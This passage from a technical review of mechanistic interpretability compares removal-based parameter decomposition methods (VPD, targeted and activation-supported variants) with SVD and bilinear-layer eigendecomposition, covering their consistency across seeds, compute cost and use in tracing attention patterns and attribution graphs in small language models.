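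Adding the term ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, with the change divided into five steps, reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. This correction assumes that the output varies smoothly. At the capped unit, the gradient and curvature are both zero, so a single-step correction still predicts no effect. With five steps, the method computes the slope at inputs of 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. Only the last slope isn't zero, so it estimates a drop of 0.6 when the true drop is 1.

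Averaging the gradient over the whole path gives the right answer. The average slope between 0 and 3 is ⅓, and multiplying it by 3 gives 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a smooth example, in which the output changes by 0.993 but the gradient at the end of the path is 0.034. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same fix for gradient-based circuit discovery.

Plain gradients did especially badly in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which compared them with measured effects in a small trained transformer. The correlation was negative for three of five random seeds and at best 0.585. The paper attributes this to gradients being small and noisy once training has converged, and recommends path averages instead.

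For a single part, though, averaging along a path takes several gradient calculations to find what one run without the part would show. It also doesn't show whether other parts can be removed at the same time. These results are a reason to distrust plain gradients, but they don't give a better definition of a part than removal does.

Attention can also saturate, when softmax already gives one token nearly all the attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that attribution patching misses such cases. It also reports that holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect of swapping a model's whole state. This problem may therefore matter less for some interventions than for others.

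VPD uses removal to find subcomponents, but Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients to estimate the influence of one subcomponent on another, as gradient × activation × causal importance. A subcomponent that feeds the capped unit could therefore have a causal importance of 1 and still have an estimated influence of zero on anything that takes the unit's output as input.

### Bilinear layers

The best reply from supporters of factorisation is to use a nonlinearity that can itself be factored. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with a layer that computes

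g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A down matrix P then maps the result to the output. The gated MLP layers in many current models have the same form, except that they also pass one of the two vectors through a nonlinear function.

To find what the layer writes in some direction u, let c = Pᵀu, and let wₐ and vₐ be the a-th rows of W and V. The output along u is

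Σₐ cₐ(wₐ · x)(vₐ · x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₐ cₐwₐvₐᵀ.

Replacing Q with ½(Q + Qᵀ) doesn't change the output, because the part this discards always contributes zero when both sides use the same x. The new matrix is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ and real eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output becomes

λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

This equation is exact and doesn't require data, gradients or removing parts. But we can't find the eigenvectors from W alone. With a single hidden unit, they lie along the sum and difference of w and v, once we scale the two vectors to the same length. So on this reply, the parts do depend on the nonlinearity, but we can sometimes calculate them from the weights.

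If no useful output directions are available, Pearce and colleagues suggest an SVD of the whole layer. They arrange its weights as a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, apply the SVD, and then split each resulting pattern of input pairs into eigenvectors.

They tested the method on small image classifiers. With the digit labels as output directions, only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In another test, a network classified images by whether they resembled either a hidden target or its negative. One eigenvector dominated and closely matched the target. One was enough because an image and its negative give the same value of (e · x)². Earlier researchers had needed the training data and a hint to solve this puzzle, but they had worked on the original network, which isn't bilinear.

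In language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit that promotes positive words when it detects a negation such as "not" together with negative sentiment. Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, approximated the circuit's output with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 at large activations. They say they picked this example by hand.

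They also checked many features in this model and in two others with 162 and 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, two eigenvectors usually predicted its strength with a correlation above 0.75. But the result depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while two measures of its quality, reconstruction error and loss recovered, changed by only about 10%.

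The negation circuit also shows that eigenvectors aren't necessarily the parts that removal would find. It behaves roughly like a product of two inputs, one for negation and one for sentiment:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The two terms on the right are the contributions of the two eigenvectors. If only x₁ is present, both are active and cancel. Removing either one makes the output nonzero, so the removal rule counts both as necessary on an input where the circuit does nothing. If we instead split the layer into a part of W that reads x₁ and a part of V that reads x₂, we can remove both parts on that input without changing the output.

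The method also covers only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row produce fourth powers of the input, which a single matrix can't describe, and attention still uses softmax. Pearce and colleagues note that an eigenvector can have several unrelated meanings. They also expect eigenvectors to be harder to interpret when many of them matter, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular to each other.

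Small models perform almost as well with bilinear layers as with SwiGLU, a common gated design. After training on the same amount of text, a six-layer model had a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gates. After 400 million tokens of further training, the converted model's loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for an unconverted copy trained on the same text. The difference is modest, but the eigenvectors describe the converted model, which may not compute everything the way the original did.

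### How parts combine

Causal importance shows that a part matters, but not how it combines with other parts. Suppose two parts each add 0.15 to a unit with a threshold of 0.2. Together they produce an output of 0.1, and removing either reduces it to 0. Then suppose two other parts each add 0.05 to a unit with no threshold. The output is again 0.1, but removing either part only halves it. All four parts have an importance of 1, although the first pair works like a logical "and" while the contributions of the second pair just add together.

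Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They expect little difficulty with the query, key, value and up matrices, because their inputs are nearly linear combinations of earlier subcomponents' outputs. The down matrices are harder because each of their subcomponents takes input from many neurons, and each neuron may respond nonlinearly to every subcomponent of the up matrix.

To see how complicated these interactions might be, they calculated an interaction score for each pair of up-matrix subcomponents. The score multiplies two measures of overlap. For subcomponents c and c′, the weight overlap is

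Σᵢ |Uᵢc||Uᵢc′| / Σᵢ Uᵢc²,

where Uᵢc is how strongly c writes to neuron i. The activation overlap measures how often both are important and strongly active on the same token, compared with c alone. A subcomponent's score with itself is 1, so a score far below 1 means that c′ barely affects the neurons c uses.

The score isn't symmetric. Suppose c and c′ are always equally active, and c writes 2 to a neuron while c′ writes 1 to it. The score is 0.5 for the effect of c′ on c, and 2 for the effect of c on c′. This makes sense, since the stronger part has more influence over whether the neuron switches on.

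In the first layer, most scores were much smaller than 1. Many of the large scores were between subcomponents that VPD had already grouped into one component, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. The second layer, whose decomposition may be faulty, had far more large scores.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect few interactions. If the same MLP layer looks up where the Eiffel Tower is and adds months of the year, training should penalize interference between the two circuits. This argument is reasonable for unrelated circuits, but it doesn't cover parts that the network uses on nearly every token, which they expect to interact with almost everything else.

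Bushnaq and colleagues call the scores crude and point out that they don't measure how much an interaction affects the model's output. The scores also ignore where a neuron is on its response curve. Two parts that both push a ReLU far above zero can have a high score even though their effects only add up. A part that adds only 0.1 could have a low score even if it determines whether a neuron crosses its threshold.

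*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions more directly, by comparing the combined effect of two parts with the sum of their separate effects. Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which gives rank-one parts with few connections. Parts of the up matrix interacted fairly broadly through the nonlinearity, while the contributions of down-matrix parts were nearly uncorrelated apart from a small group. SWD's parts differ from VPD's, but the result is a reason not to assume that interactions will be rare.

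Bilinear layers have an advantage because their weights specify exactly how strongly any two input directions interact. Applying removal-based decomposition to a bilinear model could therefore show both which parts matter and how they combine within a layer.

### Choosing parts or selecting among them

VPD learns both the parts and which of them each input needs, and either could explain why its descriptions are sparse. To separate these explanations, one could fix the parts at the singular directions, train only the importances, and compare the number of parts used with VPD's at equal output error. Literature searches found no such test. Manvi and Tajreen similarly complain that researchers have mostly used SVD to inspect matrices and haven't tested it fairly against other ways of splitting them.

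Ahmad and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained masks over fixed singular directions, but each mask applied to a whole task, and they did not compare the directions with learned parts.

Yan and colleagues compared three ways of splitting the output matrix of one MLP layer in GPT-2 small: SWD, SVD, and a random set of perpendicular write directions. SVD and the random split reproduce the matrix exactly. For all three, they ranked the parts by a gradient estimate, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. SVD and the random split both needed more active connections than SWD to preserve the model's behaviour on a task.

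This comparison favours SWD by design, because it counts each nonzero weight in a selected part as an active connection. A singular direction of this matrix has 3,840 active connections, since almost none of its entries are zero. In another experiment, SWD had about 767 parts per matrix. If it had that many here, with half as many nonzero weights in total as the original matrix, each part would have about 1,540 connections. SWD could then use twice as many parts as SVD and still have fewer connections. The selection rule also relies on gradients and chooses one set of parts per task, so the result doesn't show how many singular directions are needed for each input.

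The 67-million-parameter model would suit the missing test, since its 205 active subcomponents per token give a known cross-entropy of 2.94. One could replace the learned subcomponents with the singular directions of all 24 matrices, train a new importance predictor with the same losses, and adjust the penalty until the cross-entropy is again 2.94. If about 205 singular directions per token were enough, most of VPD's sparsity would come from selecting parts for each input. If matching the cross-entropy took thousands, the learned directions would matter a great deal.

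A second run could use directions weighted by the data and by the average sensitivity of later layers. If these closed most of the gap, averages would be enough to find good parts. If they didn't, the remaining advantage could come from thresholds and other effects on individual inputs, or from having more parts than the matrix's rank. Limiting the number of learned parts in each matrix to its rank would help tell these explanations apart.

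## Would the method find the same parts again, and at what cost?

SVD gives the same singular directions each time it is run on a matrix, except that signs can flip and directions with tied or nearly tied singular values can change. An ordinary computer can factor all 24 matrices of the 67-million-parameter language model in seconds. Removal-based decomposition finds its parts through a training run that starts from random numbers, and the result depends on settings the researcher has to choose.

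Bushnaq and colleagues list six VPD settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. Three need the most care: the strength of the importance penalty, the learning rate, and the learning rate of the adversarial search. The decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output poorly if the importance penalty is too strong, and uses too many subcomponents at once if it is too weak.

SVD's consistency is a practical advantage but isn't evidence that its parts are the right ones, because splitting every matrix into its rows would be just as repeatable. Two training runs of a decomposition by causal effect could find different parts, so agreement between them is some evidence that the network determines the parts.

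### Five runs of the same decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with five random seeds, using the main run's configuration and changing only the seed, which sets the starting values. For each part from one run, they found the most similar part from another run, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. They repeated this with transcoders.

| Parts compared | Similarity after training | Similarity before training |
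|---|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD subcomponents, as whole matrices | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD components (grouped subcomponents) | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 | – |

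Whole subcomponents score lower than their directions because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. If the read directions and the write directions each have a similarity of 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of 0.25.

All the VPD scores are well above those of untrained subcomponents, so the runs clearly have something in common. But the average is 0.28, so at least half of the subcomponents must have a best match below 0.57. The average isn't enough to tell whether most subcomponents match moderately well, or whether a quarter reappear almost exactly and the rest don't reappear at all. Someone relying on a particular subcomponent would need to know which is the case.

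Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that when a mechanism has rank above one, its subcomponents only have to add up to the right matrix, so they need not match individually. Comparing grouped subcomponents should remove this problem, but it raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping method may partly explain the small increase, because Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't tuned it carefully and it can't link subcomponents that matter at different token positions.

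Query and key subcomponents can also drift together. If the write directions in both matrices rotate by the same amount, the dot products between queries and keys stay the same. Ablation should limit this, because a masked key matrix sometimes has to work with the original query matrix. But Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently found that the write directions in these matrices agreed less than other directions, which suggests some drift remains.

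Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the scores matter. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, just as many different settings of the weights can solve the same task. That is possible, but several poor decompositions could also produce a low similarity score. A better test might be to add up the subcomponents of a matrix that are important on a given input and compare the sums between runs. The sums should agree if the runs differ only in how they divide up the same mechanisms.

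The transcoders trained on activations were much more consistent than VPD, probably because every layer's activations constrain them directly. VPD omits this constraint by design, since some of a layer's activity has no effect on the output and a good decomposition should be able to leave it out. Some of the difference in consistency may therefore come from the methods' different goals.

### Does extra capacity produce extra parts?

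The number of parts varies much less between runs than the parts themselves do. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their features whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

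The transcoders' behaviour is a known problem called feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones.

The rule that unimportant parts must be removable in any combination should prevent this kind of splitting. Suppose a two-by-two identity matrix receives inputs along eight directions, spaced 22.5 degrees apart. Two parts are enough to rebuild the matrix, but most inputs need both. A method designed to use only one active part per input could instead split the matrix into eight parts, each reading and writing one direction. The matching part alone would then give the right output for each input.

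However, the eight parts add up to four times the identity, so a filler of −3 times the identity corrects the sum. If we remove only the filler, the output is four times the correct length. If we keep only the filler and the matching part, the output is twice the correct length and points in the opposite direction. The eight-part split therefore passes when we remove all the unimportant parts together but fails when the masks vary.

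The rule still allows some splits, and VPD's frequency penalty encourages them, so the steady count holds only for a given penalty strength.

Bushnaq and colleagues also measured splitting directly by counting how many parts of a smaller decomposition had more than one match in a larger one. They counted two parts as a match if the cosine similarity between their write directions was above 0.5. In the per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the features in the small dictionary had more than one match in the large one. In VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the half-size run had more than one match in the run with four times the original number of subcomponents.

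That comparison exaggerates VPD's advantage. VPD's write directions had an average best match of only 0.48 between runs of the same size, which means many subcomponents would have no match above 0.5, let alone two. The number of alive parts is better evidence against splitting.

SPD falsely split a toy network's down matrix because its masks could go negative, which came from a small detail of its importance predictors. If a predictor's output is simply clipped at zero, there is no training signal below zero, so an unused subcomponent can never recover. SPD avoided this by giving the function a slope of 0.01 below zero, which also let the masks go negative. VPD keeps the mask at zero but still passes a weak training signal through. Bushnaq and colleagues found the cause, which is reassuring, but it is a little worrying that such a small detail could change the number of parts from about 50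 to 100.

### What a full decomposition costs

The main VPD run took 400,000 training steps and processed about 13 billion tokens, compared with about 52 billion for training the language model. But VPD uses far more computation per token, mainly because it trains a network to predict causal importance and runs the masked model several times per step.

The predictor's roughly 540 million parameters are made up as follows:

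- The input layer turns 27,648 activations into 2,048 numbers, which takes 56.6 million weights.
- Each of the eight transformer blocks has 50.3 million weights, for a total of 402.7 million.
- The output layer turns 2,048 numbers into 38,912 importances, which takes 79.7 million weights.

The total is about 19 times the 28.3 million weights in the matrices that VPD decomposes. The subcomponents' vectors add another 121 million.

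Vigouroux and Sharkey give a rule for estimating the computation in such a run by counting matrix multiplications and treating a backward pass as two forward passes. By that rule, the VPD run took about 10²⁰ operations, roughly four times as many as training the language model. SVD of the same matrices needs fewer than 10¹² operations, about a hundred million times fewer. The VPD estimate leaves out the trial runs needed to tune its settings.

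Four times the compute of the original training is manageable for a model of this size but too much for the largest language models. The compute needed might also grow faster than the model, because Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger predictors and deeper models to need more steps of adversarial search.

### Explaining fewer inputs

One way to save computation is to decompose a network only for certain inputs. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. The model correctly predicted the sport in both.

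Christensen and Smith had to change SPD's importance predictors, which used information from only one token position at a time. If a sentence contains the word "bank" twice, the original predictors might have to give both occurrences the same importance even if only one affects the answer. They added a small attention layer so that the predictors could use information from other positions. They also masked random subsets of the matrices while leaving the others intact. Otherwise, training could have used spare weights to build a new circuit that produced the right answers in a different way.

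The method found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions for either name in the original model made it much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other example.

Christensen and Smith also compared SPD with SVD, but only on a toy transformer with two attention layers. The model's task was to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and predict the token that had followed it. SPD needed 16 subcomponents. Eleven were in the second layer's value matrix, which had to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens, and the other five query, key and value matrices had one each. A greedy low-rank approximation based on SVD needed more parts to match the model's output.

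This result favours removal-based decomposition, but the network is tiny and performs a single task. A low-rank approximation also uses the same directions at every position, whereas SPD can select different subcomponents at each one. SPD's advantage could therefore come from better selection as well as better directions.

A more serious problem with decomposing a network on only two sentences, which Vigouroux and Sharkey explain, is that activations from so few inputs cover only a small part of the space, so nothing constrains what the subcomponents do elsewhere. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran this kind of decomposition on two short prompts in a 12-block transformer, the subcomponents reproduced the right outputs on those prompts, but removing them from the model badly disrupted its predictions on other text.

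### Targeted decomposition

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed targeted decomposition (tPD) to fix this. It trains simultaneously on the target inputs that the researcher wants to explain and on ordinary text from the model's training data. As in VPD, each matrix has a set of subcomponents and a remainder.

On target inputs, an adversarial search can remove any fraction of the remainder, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On other inputs, the remainder stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of input, but not to the remainder. The loss is therefore lowest when mechanisms that the target inputs never use stay in the remainder and the subcomponents interfere as little as possible with other text.

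tPD was cheaper in the toy network that computes 100 functions. With three of the 100 input features as its target, it found the three matching parts of the up matrix with as few as five subcomponents available. It took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition.

For the 67-million-parameter language model, Vigouroux and Sharkey used two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Two runs with different seeds gave very similar read directions and somewhat less similar write directions in the query and key matrices. They also decomposed the model on each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents from the run on both prompts, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs: 32 in both, 18 in only the numpy run, and 19 in only the pandas run.

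These are encouraging signs of consistency, but the test is much easier than the one for full VPD. Each prompt has three tokens, and the first is the same in both, so each matrix receives only five different activation vectors. With so few vectors to explain, the read directions can differ much less between runs.

tPD also gives coarser parts than a full decomposition. On the same two prompts, the full VPD decomposition uses 1,708 subcomponents, while tPD uses 77. tPD can merge two subcomponents if they are always active together at constant strength on the target inputs. Full and targeted decompositions therefore give different parts for the same behaviour, and the level of detail depends on how varied the target data is.

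A larger test used CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. tPD found 1,638 subcomponents, with about 90 in use per token, using roughly 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. The run had an eighth as many steps and a much smaller predictor. A model made of only these subcomponents diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language tested.

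Vigouroux and Sharkey say that the CSS decomposition, with an adversarial divergence of 0.45, is at least as accurate as the full one. The full decomposition had a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, but on general text. CSS is repetitive and probably easier to reproduce, so a fair comparison would test both decompositions on CSS.

They also decomposed a 12-block transformer with 85 million parameters outside its vocabulary matrices, again using the numpy and pandas prompts. This gave 248 subcomponents, or about three or four per matrix. They don't compare tPD with SVD on any of these models.

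Targeting makes it easier to miss redundant mechanisms, since any mechanism that isn't needed to reproduce the target outputs can end up in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this by removing a subcomponent from the full model and from a model made only of the active subcomponents. If the removal does much more damage in the smaller model, something in the remainder was probably performing the same function. They found many missed parts in a toy network built with redundant attention layers, and some signs of missing parts in the CSS decomposition, but not in the 12-block one.

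### Grounding the parts in activations

Training on the output of the matrix itself also saves computation, because it avoids working backwards from the end of the network. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) does this with activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD trains rank-one parts of a weight matrix together with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, and pairs each part with one of the autoencoder's features.

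For an input x, the output of the matrix is approximated by

ŷ = g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + … + g_C(v_C · x)u_C

where g is 1 if the paired feature is active and 0 if it isn't. One term in the training loss measures the squared difference between ŷ and the matrix's real output Wx. Another measures how well the features reconstruct the residual stream. The features thus determine when each part is on, and they also suggest what it means.

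Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest with eight billion parameters. They trained every method on two billion tokens, with an average of 32 parts active per token. They measured readability with intruder detection, where guessing scores 0.20.

| Model and matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with the local loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP up | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
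| Gemma-2-2B, MLP down | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

ASPD's parts were far more readable than VPD's in all three models, and they overlapped less in the two larger ones. On Gemma, the average overlap between the tokens that activate two parts was 0.03 for ASPD and 0.44 for VPD. ASPD's advantage was less consistent over a transcoder, which did slightly better on Qwen. This comparison doesn't include SVD.

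VPD's scores may partly reflect the difficulty of tuning it. Bushnaq and colleagues found its parts about as readable as ordinary transcoder features once they ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same threshold, but VPD still scored close to chance on the larger models. Masking one matrix in a deep network may also change the final output too little to train VPD well. In that case, the results would show a real weakness of using the final output to find parts one matrix at a time.

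ASPD is faster because it drops much of the removal-based definition. Its parts don't have to add up to the original weights, and training doesn't test whether the inactive parts can be removed in any combination. It also doesn't check whether a part affects the network's final output, so a part can be active and readable on inputs where it has no effect on that output. Cao and colleagues tested VPD's losses for adding up to the weights and for removability, but left them out because they had mixed or harmful effects on the paper's measures. Those measures score how readable and distinct the parts are, so they wouldn't necessarily show the benefit of a stricter definition.

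Without those constraints, ASPD also loses VPD's protection against needless splitting. Cao and colleagues decomposed each of the 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 parts, eight times the matrix's highest possible rank. They chose that number in advance, so it doesn't measure how many mechanisms the matrices contain.

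## Which parts serve better for tracing and editing behaviour?

People split weight matrices to trace or edit a network's computations. Bushnaq and colleagues made the fullest attempt to do both with removal-based parts, using their 67-million-parameter model to study attention, trace a few predictions from input to output, and rewrite one behaviour by hand.

### Parts that span attention heads

Researchers usually apply SVD to one attention head at a time, because each head has its own QK matrix. VPD instead splits a layer's full query matrix and full key matrix, each of which contains all six heads. A query subcomponent therefore has one read direction, shared by all the heads, and a write direction of 768 numbers, 128 for each head. In the second layer, most query and key subcomponents had some weight in every head. None was confined to a single head, which would require its numbers for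 the other five to be close to zero.

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so splitting both matrices also splits the score. Let x be the vector at the position that attends and y the vector at the position it attends to. Query part i reads along aᵢ and writes pᵢ into a given head, while key part j reads along bⱼ and writes kⱼ. Then

query = Σᵢ (aᵢ · x) pᵢ and key = Σⱼ (bⱼ · y) kⱼ.

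If R is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens, multiplying out gives, up to a constant scale,

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · x)(pᵢᵀ R kⱼ)(bⱼ · y).

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the two parts. The middle factor is fixed for a given pair of parts, head and distance. The second layer has 15 alive query parts and 48 alive key parts, which makes 720 pairs. The dead parts and the remainders add terms too, but these should matter little if the decomposition is good.

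The rotation lets a pair of parts favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. Suppose both parts write into a plane that turns by 30 degrees per token, and their directions line up at a distance of one token. The middle factor is then highest for the previous token, zero at a distance of four and most negative at seven. A real head of this size has 64 such planes, which turn at different speeds.

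One pair in the second layer works much like this. It consists of the query part and key part that are important on nearly every token, which also have the largest weights of any parts in their matrices. In several heads, their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. One of these heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Subtracting just this pair's contribution from the attention scores had a similar effect on the prompts they examined.

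Ablating any other query part made no visible difference to average attention over many prompts, but a part that matters on few tokens can hardly change that average. Deleting one rank-one part disrupted the same behaviour in several heads at once, which is stronger evidence.

The same query part pairs with a second key part, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, a few tokens back in some heads and many tokens back in another.

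SVD of a single head's QK matrix can't represent this arrangement as two pairs, because it matches each query direction with exactly one key direction. If a head contained only these two pairs, its QK matrix at a given distance would be

a(αb₁ + βb₂)ᵀ,

where a is the shared query direction, b₁ and b₂ are the two key directions, and α and β are the middle factors. This matrix has rank one, so SVD returns a single part whose key direction mixes "any token" with "punctuation". The mixture also changes with distance, because α and β do.

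Applying SVD to the stacked query and key matrices instead would also give singular directions that span heads. The score formula would still hold, since it holds for any exact split of the two matrices. But doubling the query numbers in one of the rotating planes and halving the key numbers there changes the singular directions of both matrices while leaving every score unchanged. Ablating a subcomponent has the same effect before and after this rescaling, provided its write direction is rescaled to match. The removal rule is therefore better suited to splitting queries and keys separately, and SVD to splitting their product.

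Some behaviours are less spread out across heads. The query part for forms of "to be" and similar verbs has most of its weight in one head and some in a second. It is strongly active on most such verbs, but usually important only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes earlier, as in "there is". Two key parts respond to those words, and the query part has little effect without a matching key. Someone who looked only at what activates the query part would label it a verb detector and miss this condition. The part doesn't detect these constructions precisely, though, since it often directs attention to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

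### Tracing a closing bracket

Given the prompt "< u , v", the model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547. Hundreds of subcomponents are important on a typical prompt, but many of them contribute to other predictions. To find the ones that contribute to this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and fitted new importances for this prompt alone. The loss rewarded a high probability for ">" after "v" and penalised large importances.

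They then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the remaining subcomponents at particular token positions and whose edges are gradient-based estimates of one node's influence on another. To count only direct influence, they blocked gradients from passing through any other subcomponent.

The importances were fitted in two ways. The first used the importances themselves as masks, so a part with an importance of 0 was always fully absent. The resulting graph of 14 parts predicted ">" correctly but failed completely under adversarial ablation. The second required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks, and its graph had 158 parts.

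In the larger graph, the second layer's query part for recent tokens and the two key parts that pair with it bring information about "<" forward to "v". In the third layer, the query parts at "v" draw partly on that information and match key parts that respond to opening brackets and similar symbols. MLP parts in the last two layers then raise the score of ">".

Deleting parts from the original model supports much of this account.

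| Parts deleted | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| One fourth-layer down-matrix part | 0.158 |
| One third-layer down-matrix part | 0.243 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| The graph's second-layer attention-output parts at "v" | 0.015 |
| The graph's third-layer attention-output parts at "v" | 0.02 |
| The graph's fourth-layer attention-output parts at "v", except one | 0.498 |

After the third-layer attention deletion, the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer the right kind. A part can have a large effect on this prediction without being specific to brackets. Deleting the one fourth-layer part left out of the last row ruins the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this is because the part sets the typical size of later activations.

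The small graph has some use because it includes both down-matrix parts from the table, and its main route runs from "<" through the third layer's attention to those parts. But the route described in the paper doesn't pass through the second layer's attention, which the original model clearly needs.

The choice of masks can hide this, as a test on the larger graph shows. When the researchers deleted the second-layer attention-output parts and used the importances as masks, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 in the original model.

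### Why a small circuit can predict too well

The same thing happened with "The princess lost", where the model predicts "her", and the figures are more complete.

| Prediction | How the parts were chosen | Parts | Original model | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" | Importances as masks | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her" | Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
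| "his" (for a prince) | Random and adversarial masks | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Six parts give the right answer with more confidence than the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts raise the score of "her" but don't suppress the pathways that favour other words.

Suppose part A adds 2 to the score of the right word, part B adds 3 to the score of a wrong word, and part C subtracts 2 from the wrong word's score. With all three parts, the scores are 2 and 1, so if these are the only two words, the right one has a probability of 0.73. With A alone, the scores are 2 and 0, and the probability rises to 0.88. A search that tests only this case would discard B and C. But C offsets most of B's effect, so if we remove C and leave B in place, the scores are 2 and 3, and the probability falls to 0.27.

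If we keep both A and C, no partial or complete removal of B can take the probability below 0.73. An adversarial search would therefore keep C and discard B, even though B affects the original model's confidence. The loss rewards a high probability for the chosen word and doesn't penalise one that is too high. This is probably why even the larger graphs give "her" a probability of 1 when the importances are used as masks. The graphs show what keeps the answer likely, which is slightly different from how the model arrives at 0.586. The paper also describes an alternative, which is to require the graph to match all the model's output probabilities at that position.

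The masks may not account for the whole difference in size between the two kinds of graph, because the searches that found the smaller graphs also used a stronger penalty on importances. For the bracket prompt, the penalty was twice as strong in the search that found 14 parts as in the one that found 158. For the princess prompt, it was about 11 times as strong. A weaker penalty would probably have left more parts in the small graphs. The failures under adversarial ablation don't depend on this size comparison.

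Using random masks alone didn't solve the problem. A princess graph fitted this way had 14 parts, and adversarial ablation again pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

The same concern applies to any circuit found by switching parts off and checking that the model still gives the same answer, including Ahmad and colleagues' circuits of singular directions. These circuits may leave out directions that the model needs, though we can't estimate how many from the VPD graphs. Outside the QK matrices, the discarded directions still carried activity from a similar prompt, so some competing pathways probably stayed active. That may make these circuits less misleading than the six-part graph. One could test them by restoring random or adversarially chosen fractions of the original activity along the discarded directions and checking whether the model's prediction stays the same.

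Small circuits can still suggest specific hypotheses to test, even when their graphs are very incomplete. With the six parts found for the princess prompt, the model also predicted "her" after "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895. When it ran the princess prompt with the six parts found for the prince, it predicted "his". The four parts that carry gender in the prince graph respond in both male and female contexts, so Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that "his" may be the default unless something signals otherwise.

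### What an attribution graph leaves out

A graph of the influences between parts shows how strong each influence was on one prompt, but not the rule that connects the parts. Even if every ablation confirmed the graph, it would not be an algorithm, because one would still have to run the original model to calculate its output for that prompt.

Suppose a later part receives 2a from an earlier part whose activity is a. On a prompt where a = 1, the gradient is 2, so the attribution (gradient times activity) is also 2. If the later part received a² instead, the gradient and attribution on that prompt would be the same. But on a second prompt, where a = 3, the later part would receive 6 in the first case and 9 in the second. The attribution graph for the first prompt would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't use it to predict what happens on the second.

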